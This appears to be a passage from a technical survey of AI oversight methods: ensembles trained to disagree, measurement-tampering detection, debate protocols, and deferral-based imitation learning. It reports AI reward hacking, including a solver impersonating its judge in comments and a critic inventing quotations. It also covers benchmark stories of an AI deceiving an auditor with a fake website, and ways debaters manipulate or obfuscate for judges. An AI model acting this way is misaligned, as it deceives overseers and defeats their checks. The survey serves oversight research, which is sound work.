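| 50% cat | 50% cat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% cat | 100% cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement within ensembles of five image classifiers gave little warning of unfamiliar images beyond the uncertainty of single networks. The unfamiliar images came from other collections or had artificial changes such as blur and fog. The members disagreed more on these images overall, but among images on which single networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Any remaining difference was a few percentage points or not statistically significant. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also distinguishes the variance of such ensembles from established notions of uncertainty.

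This matters because a network that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence. One that classifies animals by their background may confidently label a cow on a beach a camel, and five such networks may all do the same. However, Abe and colleagues did not choose their images so that two competing rules would give different answers. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained differed widely on sentences where such rules did give different answers, so ordinary ensembles sometimes expose a shortcut.

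Language models show a similar mixture. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined code that models wrote from incomplete task descriptions. The models' answers were inconsistent 2.79 times as often as with complete descriptions. But on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, the answers all followed a single interpretation, so comparing them did not reveal that the description was incomplete.

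### Three methods that train for disagreement

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get every photo right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. Their method, DivDis, and two similar ones, D-BAT and ACE, find both rules in three steps:

1. Train two or more classifiers to give the correct labels for the training photos.
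2. Penalize them for agreeing on unlabeled photos from the new situation, which include some cows on sand and camels on grass.
3. Have a person label a few photos on which the classifiers differ, and keep the classifier that gets them right.

The methods differ mainly in the penalty. DivDis trains one network with several heads, or output layers, and penalizes mutual information, a measure of how well one head's answers predict another's. Simply rewarding disagreement could produce a head that uses the same features as another but always gives the opposite answer on new photos. Its answers would then be completely predictable from the other head's.

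D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model normally and then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled photos. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to "cow", the penalty for each photo is

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models give different answers, if each draws its answer independently. The penalty falls to zero only when they are certain to differ.

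In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue that both penalties depend on a hidden assumption about the mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the rules give different answers. In their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and the penalty applies only to the photos on which the heads already differ most.

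#### ACE on ten unlabeled photos

For two heads, the ACE loss has a part for the labeled photos and a part for the new ones:

L = L_labeled + λ·L_new

L_labeled = average over labeled photos of [ℓ₁(correct label) + ℓ₂(correct label)]

L_new = average over set A of [ℓ₁(cow) + ℓ₂(camel)] + average over set B of [ℓ₁(camel) + ℓ₂(cow)]

Here ℓ₁(cow) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the first head gives to "cow", and the other terms follow the same pattern. Set A contains the new photos most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second. Set B contains those most likely to get the reverse. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both heads must label the training photos correctly and become more confident in opposite answers on the selected new photos.

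Suppose there are ten new photos. The animal and background rules differ on four of them, so the true mix rate is 0.4. Early in training, the heads differ only slightly:

| New photo | First head: cow | Second head: cow | Chance of cow, then camel | Chance of camel, then cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4–6: camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
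| 7: cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.36** | 0.16 |
| 8: cow on sand | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 9: camel on grass | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | **0.36** |
| 10: camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

With a lower bound of 0.2, ACE selects two of the ten photos, putting photo 7 in set A and photo 9 in set B. Each contributes −log 0.6 − log 0.6, or about 1.02, to the loss. Training reduces the loss by making the first head more confident that photo 7 shows a cow and photo 9 a camel, and the second head more confident of the opposite. Once each head gives its answer a probability of 0.95, each photo contributes only about 0.10.

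The first head now classifies by animal and the second by background. Photos 8 and 10 will probably follow the same pattern, because they resemble the selected ones. If a person labels photo 7 as a cow, that one label shows that the first head is right.

The other two methods train for a different amount of disagreement. DivDis trains its heads to be statistically independent. Half of the ten photos show cows and half show grass, so independent heads would differ on five photos. D-BAT trains for disagreement on all ten. With the probabilities in the table, its penalty is 0.65 for photo 7 but 2.35 for each ordinary cow on grass, so the penalty is largest where the two rules should agree.

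ACE has the same problem if the developer sets the lower bound too high. A bound of 0.6 requires three photos in each set, but there are only two cows on sand and two camels on grass. The penalty would therefore also force the heads to disagree about some ordinary photos. Daniels and colleagues proved that the pair of true rules achieves the lowest possible ACE penalty only if the bound is no higher than the true rate of either kind of disagreement. But other pairs of rules may also achieve that minimum, so training may still find the wrong pair.

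### What the image experiments found

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a lower bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis had its own best results at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the mathematics predicts.

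They also tested the methods on Waterbirds, a set of photos of land birds and waterbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. One head should learn the type of bird and the other the background. The last column gives the accuracy for the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Bird type | Background | Bird type, hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
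| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in recognizing birds is small compared with the variation between runs. It has a clearer advantage in learning the background rule. This is useful for oversight because two cleanly separated rules differ on the photos that matter and agree on the rest. But the choice of lower bound made a difference of 17 percentage points on the hardest combination.

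Lee, Yao and Finn removed every photo with a mismatched bird and background from the training data, so that the background predicted the bird perfectly. DivDis then reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Using a few labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0 percent. The ordinary ensemble had no good member to pick, so training for disagreement was essential.

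The gains from D-BAT varied by task. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on digits whose color always revealed the answer, then tested them on digits with random colors. An ordinary model was right 12.3 percent of the time, while the better of two D-BAT models was right 90.2 percent of the time. D-BAT also raised the accuracy of tumor detection on tissue slides from a new hospital from 80.3 to 93.1 percent, but it made almost no difference on photos of household objects.

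In one experiment, they tested ensembles of four classifiers on images of objects unlike those the classifiers had learned to recognize. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 90 percent, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70 percent. A router could therefore have flagged far more of these images for review with D-BAT.

### Telling real success from faked measurements

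A test closer to alignment concerns measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several measurements indicate a success that never happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets, one of which turns the diamond example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* into short Python programs. In each program, one piece of code protects a diamond in a vault and another tries to steal it. Three checks measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and test whether their printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the stealing code removes the diamond, but all three checks still indicate a diamond because an equally hard rock remains and the protecting code has rewritten the other two checks.

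Another dataset contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system with a profit target. An auditor looks at a bank's website, calls the bank and analyzes the transactions. In some stories the system makes the money, and in others it plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a fake bank website.

Developers have trusted examples, which are simple enough to rule out tampering, and untrusted ones, for which they don't know the truth. The rules "the diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" fit the trusted examples equally well. A detector has to learn the first rule without labels for cases where the two differ. It is tested on pairs of one real and one faked success, and its score is how often it rates the real one higher. Guessing would score 50 percent.

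Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to these two datasets, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The checks almost always pass when the diamond is there, so the rules differ almost only when the checks pass and the diamond is missing. The researchers therefore used only the half of the ACE penalty that covers this case. This also identified which head was the detector, so they didn't have to choose one themselves.

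ACE came within 1 percentage point of the best method on the vault programs, and on the stories it clearly beat the simple baselines and DivDis. The best method, called probing for evidence of tampering, scored higher than ACE on both datasets, with 98.5 and 96.1 percent. It learns from failed tampering attempts. If the hardness check passes and the other two fail, something has probably interfered with the measurements. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the model's internal activity in these cases from its activity on trusted examples, and can then often recognize successful tampering too.

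ACE does not use those contradictions, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it for systems sophisticated enough to leave no trace of failed attempts. They did not test this case, although failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the other two datasets from Roger and colleagues. The researchers also gave ACE a favorable lower bound of 0.1, matching the roughly 10 percent of untrusted examples that were faked successes. A developer facing real tampering would not know that figure. The researchers had also scripted or prompted the tampering in these datasets, rather than training a model that learned to tamper.

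### Recovering the goal in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE to find an agent's intended goal. After the usual CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin away from its usual place. The researchers saved images of its first 50 steps in each level. ACE compared these with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level.

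A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the coin. The agent trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE agent pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
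| ACE agent after a person picked the coin | 71.7% |

A person's single choice between two images therefore accounted for half of the 12.6-point gain over the standard agent. The other half needed no human input, because an agent that pursues both candidate goals will also collect coins. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

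The agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, and the reported figures don't separate the levels where it ignored the coin from those where it died on the way. Armstrong and colleagues, who include the developers of ACE, conclude that the problem is solvable, but their evidence comes from one game with two easily recognized goals.

### What the search requires

All three methods need unlabeled examples in which the rules give different answers. If every new photo showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the penalty could not separate animal from background. The examples don't have to match the eventual situation exactly, but a poor match weakens the result. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT reached 73.3 percent accuracy when the unlabeled images showed cars and trucks, but 58.0 percent when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats, compared with 50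 percent for guessing. For an AI system that might behave differently once it has more power, developers would need realistic examples of situations that have not yet occurred.

These methods also need a good guess at the mix rate. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis and D-BAT could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix rate did not suit them. For ACE, Daniels and colleagues propose trying several lower bounds on the mix rate and keeping the highest one that does not sharply raise the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the cutoff for a "sharp" rise knowing the right answers.

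The type of network matters as well. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train a simple network and a ResNet on the same labeled images, with two different sets of unlabeled ones. With one unlabeled set, the simple network reached 89 percent accuracy and the ResNet 57 percent. With the other, the simple network fell to 55 percent and the ResNet rose to 77 percent. Success on one problem is therefore weak evidence about which setup will work on the next.

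#### Too many rules fit

Training more models does not remove these difficulties. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two. A flexible enough network can fit all the training labels and still give any combination of answers on new inputs. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label ten new photos "cow" or "camel", and about 10³⁰ ways to label a hundred.

Even a very diverse group of rules can lack a good one. Suppose two new photos show cows. One rule calls both camels, another calls only the first a cow, and a third calls only the second a cow. No two rules agree on more than one photo, yet none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues proved that such groups exist for larger sets of inputs too. The methods work in practice because networks learn some rules much more easily than others. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as a search among the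 few simplest rules, so it may miss an intended goal that is more complicated than several wrong ones.

Disagreement between the models can be enough for oversight, even if none of them is right. In the example, a router would send both cow photos to a person. But models trained to disagree may do so for irrelevant reasons. Suppose all the new photos are darker than the training photos. A second model could copy the first on bright photos and give the opposite answer on dark ones. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first model on every new photo, but the disagreements would have nothing to do with animals or backgrounds. Reviewers would have to check every new photo. ACE limits this problem by penalizing agreement on only some of the photos, but Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that its heads can still differ over unrelated features.

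#### Someone has to pick the right rule

Most of the accuracy figures assume a perfect choice between the rules. Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which head had learned which rule, and Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best available model would be chosen. The figures therefore measure whether the group contained a good rule, not whether a person would have found it. Lee, Yao and Finn did test the choice, and DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. But people can easily label something like a cow, and training models to differ does not help them settle disagreements on tasks they cannot check.

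#### Goals in large language models

The closest work on large language models concerns preferences. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, gave a reward model with 2 billion parameters 100 heads, all trained on the same human choices. Fixed random components kept the heads from becoming identical. The method gives more weight to the heads that best match a few new choices. If head k has total error Lₖ on those choices, its weight is proportional to e^(−Lₖ), so a head that makes two fewer mistakes gets about seven times the weight. With as few as one to five new examples, this raised accuracy by 20 percent across 32 tasks involving different users' preferences.

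The heads had learned different interpretations of the same data, but their range was limited because reweighting can only combine what they have already learned. Weighting them toward harmless answers raised accuracy on a test of harmlessness from 50.9 to 57.7 percent, while a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3 percent.

These heads score answers rather than act, so they don't differ in the way agents with different goals do. Researchers have not yet shown that they can train large language models to behave alike throughout training while pursuing different goals, including the intended one. The penalty would also be harder to define, because two agents may take different steps toward the same goal, or the same steps toward different goals. Comparing their individual actions could therefore reward differences in method rather than in goals.

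## Second reply: break the task into parts a human can check

Models trained to differ produce disagreements, but people may settle them wrongly when the task is hard to supervise. The second reply is to give people an easier question by asking them to judge only a small claim on which the answer depends, rather than a whole program or safety analysis.

### From a large question to a small one

Splitting a task that is hard to check into smaller questions that a human can judge is called decomposition. Three well-known proposals use it:

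- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model help with harder questions.
- In recursive reward modeling, people train models to help them evaluate other models. To judge a long report, a person might use one helper that checks citations and another that checks calculations, each trained on its own easier task. The person's judgments then train a reward model for writing reports.
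- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, and each earns a reward for winning. The debaters choose which part of the question to dispute, so the judge doesn't have to plan the split.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. One model wrote the code, and another reviews it. Their dispute narrows in five steps:

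1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer challenges a single step, which calls a software library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program will run with a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

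The judge can now look up the version without reading the rest of the code. This shortcut works if the reviewer attacked the weakest point it could find. If the coder's claim holds up even there, the judge has some reason to trust the rest.

Breaking up a task can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. Suppose an argument has a million steps, each simple enough for a person to check. If the argument contains an error, at least one half of it does too. The challenger picks that half, the debaters split it again, and after about 20 rounds a single step remains, because 2²⁰ is about a million. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that a few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks.

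### Why two copies of one model can expose an error

If two copies of a model both believe that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. In a debate, though, the second copy gains nothing by agreeing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used one network to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions. If a share r of a judge's votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The critic was therefore rewarded for finding flaws even in solutions it would have written itself.

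Finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding it, because a critic can concentrate on one step of a finished solution or run code on an input its author never tried. But the judge also has to recognize the flaw. Suppose both copies would give the same 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. Comparing their answers exposes none of these errors. If the critic finds a real flaw in 60 percent of the wrong answers, and the judge recognizes 80 percent of those flaws, a debate exposes 24 of the 50 errors, a coverage of 48 percent. The critic will also attack the 950 right answers. If it persuades the judge 4 percent of the time, the judge will reject 38 of them.

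Debate can't help when neither copy can discover the mistake. It also can't reward the critic for pointing out a flaw that the judge doesn't accept as one.

#### What happens in training

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of solutions used this trick by the time training was 30 percent complete. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

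With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. This stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did not help.

Debate also gave the critic a reason to fool the judge. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think debaters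 will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

#### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the models. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, the same model criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged it. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the strong model defended without a critic.

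The critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, although the gain in one of them was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. With the critic, judges in these pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without it.

In the other two pairings, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single criticism gave almost all the benefit, so the experiment supports using a critic but offers little evidence that narrowing a dispute over several rounds helps.

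### Flaws that nobody can locate

A challenger may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. An obfuscated argument splits a claim into parts in such a way that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. If a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of similar size, a quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

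A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims about the ranges is false, but the challenger can only guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate continues in a range that has no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. A judge could run the quick test here, but many questions have no such shortcut. Obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

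One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can check. For the program change, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which would lose much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the challenger does not have to locate the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge one directly. In the last round, the prover's reward is

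reward = c·(h − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability that the subclaim is true, and h is 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. The prover sets c to +1 if it considers p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

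In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten assertions is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each assertion then has a 0.9 probability of being true, but the original claim has a probability of zero. Suppose people could check a range directly. If the prover picks a range blindly and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average reward is

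0.9·0.1 − 0.1·0.9 = 0

The prover also gets an average reward of zero for calling 0.9 too high, so it gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's reward low. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

#### The cost to honest arguments

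The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. To win reliably, an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning that claim would require a quarter of the favorable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4, and a 1 percent doubt about each study puts at most 4 percent doubt on the conclusion. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the proof. The protocol rejects true claims whose only supporting arguments are fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend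 as erring on the side of safety.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the claim splits. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, that is only 1/4,096, although the reward in the last round can be as large as 1. Such a small advantage could be hard to detect in noisy training. The estimator also needs more computing power to keep dishonest provers below this small reward.

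### Mistakes on the small questions

Prover-estimator debate ends with a human answer that the theorem assumes is correct. Narrowing the dispute makes that answer easier to give, but it also means one mistake can decide the whole debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such mistakes by making its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

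If these rates are 5 and 10 percent, at most 15 percent of false claims would pass one round of checking, and at most about 0.3 percent would pass three independent rounds. But if a person makes the same mistake each time, three rounds may catch no more false claims than one round would.

#### Can people judge debates?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, each participant heard from a single model that argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy went from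 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, gave a score of 65.3 percent.

Results for model judges were mixed. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven model judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 versus 8.6 percent). In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8 versus 11.1 percent). Diversity may therefore help among judges as well as debaters.

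Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, created 68 debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of them, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick in the judge's mind. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side named the real culprit. This figure may overstate the effect, because the researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six model judges.

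Speaking order made a larger difference. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Developers could balance this by showing each debate in both orders to different judges. Rhetorical tricks are harder to remove. They might cancel out if both debaters used them equally well, but training would still reward each debater for learning them.

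#### When people know the model is usually right

People who oversee a capable model will often expect its answers to be correct. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple protocols under this condition and found no overall advantage for either. In the smaller-scale task, 192 people each answered four difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which was right on 75 percent of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, which was not a significant difference.

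In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, and those are the cases oversight most needs to catch. The arguments also made people more skeptical in general. Talking to the model raised the odds people gave its answer about threefold if they had read both arguments, and about fivefold if they had not.

The other protocol, GPT-4's research suggestions, may have failed partly because many of the suggestions were poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and judged only 39 percent likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

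Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On general-knowledge questions, people were most often right when they did not consult the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question they can.

Neither protocol was a multi-round debate. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with a leading model that simply argued for its preferred answer. Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison, because their single model argued for an assigned answer. Elasky and colleagues let the model choose its answer, but their judges were models.

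A judge can also reach the correct verdict without finding the flaw. The critic that invented quotations could persuade a judge to reject a wrong solution for a false reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies measure only the verdict. It offers five datasets in which experts have identified the errors, so researchers can test whether judges find them too.

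### Allowing for a share of wrong human answers

Geoffrey Irving, who introduced debate with two colleagues in 2018, proposed a way to contain systematic human errors in 2025. His protocol assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. A proponent argues that a claim is true, and a challenger tries to defeat it under three additional rules:

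1. The challenger commits in advance to a way of marking questions on which it will not accept the human answer.
2. It may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. When the debate reaches a marked question, the challenger may overwrite the human answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win only with an argument that survives every permitted set of wrong answers. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so the challenger can overwrite 100 answers. An argument that rests on one answer fails because the challenger will overwrite it. An argument that rests on a majority of 1,000 answers survives if 700 support it, since at least 600 still will after the challenger overwrites 100. If only 540 support it, the challenger can reduce them to 440 and win.

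In practice, the list of marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger at the start and asking it about each question separately, resetting it each time. Developers can check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on a random sample of questions. But the copy may have to work out many difficult cases in advance.

The main weakness is that ε depends on the set of questions. People may err on only 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but training could steer debaters toward that 1 percent, or toward strange questions people rarely see.

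If the limit applies to ordinary questions, the challenger might be able to mark nearly every question that arises in a debate, because those questions rarely arise elsewhere. It could then defeat true claims as easily as false ones. If the limit instead applies to the questions that arise in debates, people might get 60 percent of them wrong while the challenger could correct only 1 percent. Developers can see which questions trained debaters raise, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

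Choosing ε is also difficult without an answer key. Teams of experts could estimate how often ordinary judges err by spending much longer than those judges on a sample of questions. Developers could instead raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it slightly, but this would only show how much error the work can tolerate, without measuring how often judges err.

### Judgment and correlated evidence

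Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using these protocols for alignment research. First, some of the smaller questions still require the kind of judgment that people get wrong, such as what an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model implies about a new one. Experts can disagree about this, and there may be no simple fact, like the library version, to settle it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

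Their other objection is that people could judge every part correctly and still combine the parts wrongly. Debate usually breaks a claim into the parts of a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if they are all true. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities from studies that may share mistakes, and checking the studies one at a time does not reveal how much their mistakes overlap.

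Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection. The estimator can express the belief that several subclaims will fail together, and the stability condition limits the damage no matter how errors coincide. But the computation in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The debate also follows only one subclaim at each level, so the person at the end does not directly judge how the subclaims are related.

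Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer studies to check and combine, and fewer correlations to consider. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original studies all relied on the same false assumption, the new ones could score well by reproducing their mistaken conclusions.

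## Whether any model in the group has learned the intended behavior

If one model in the group has learned the intended rule, it exposes every error the others share by disagreeing with them. If none has, a unanimous answer does not prove that the answer is correct. Theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the intended rule is among the hypotheses being compared.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

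*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops the idea of deferring to a person when models disagree into a method with mathematical guarantees. The learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator, in an environment that never restarts, so the effects of one bad mistake could be permanent.

The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Every hypothesis has a prior weight, which expresses how plausible it is before the learner sees any data. When the demonstrator acts, hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight and the others lose it. At each step, the learner does three things:

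1. It keeps the plausible hypotheses. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

Suppose the demonstrator handles customer complaints and three hypotheses are plausible.

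| | Refund | Refuse | Delete the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Third hypothesis | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Learner acts alone | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 70 percent, so the learner asks the demonstrator 30 percent of the time. If the first hypothesis is true, the learner will never delete the account on its own, however many other hypotheses assign deletion a high probability. False hypotheses can make the learner ask more often, but they can't make it take an action that the true hypothesis rules out.

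Cohen and colleagues proved that this protection lasts. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the probability that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. The learner also queries the demonstrator less and less often. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge, as long as actions have the same effect whoever takes them. This last bound on the event's probability is weak, because it falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

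In their toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The learner had 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and ran for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request. Over 20 runs, it asked the agent an average of 487 times, or for about 4 percent of requests, and no client quit. The theorem's guarantee is far weaker, because its limit on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, which a run of 32,768 steps could never reach.

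All these results assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Developers also need to set α well below the true hypothesis's prior weight, which they don't know. A tiny α is safer, but the learner then considers more hypotheses and asks more questions.

### How many questions the learner must ask

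Cohen announced the result in a post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is about whether a trained model pursues the goal its training was meant to instill. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the papers on human feedback and latent knowledge, described a case in which the learner has to ask about nearly everything. The table shows this case with four hypotheses and four decisions, where A is always the right action and B is a catastrophe.

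| Decision | True hypothesis | First bad one | Second bad one | Third bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | A |
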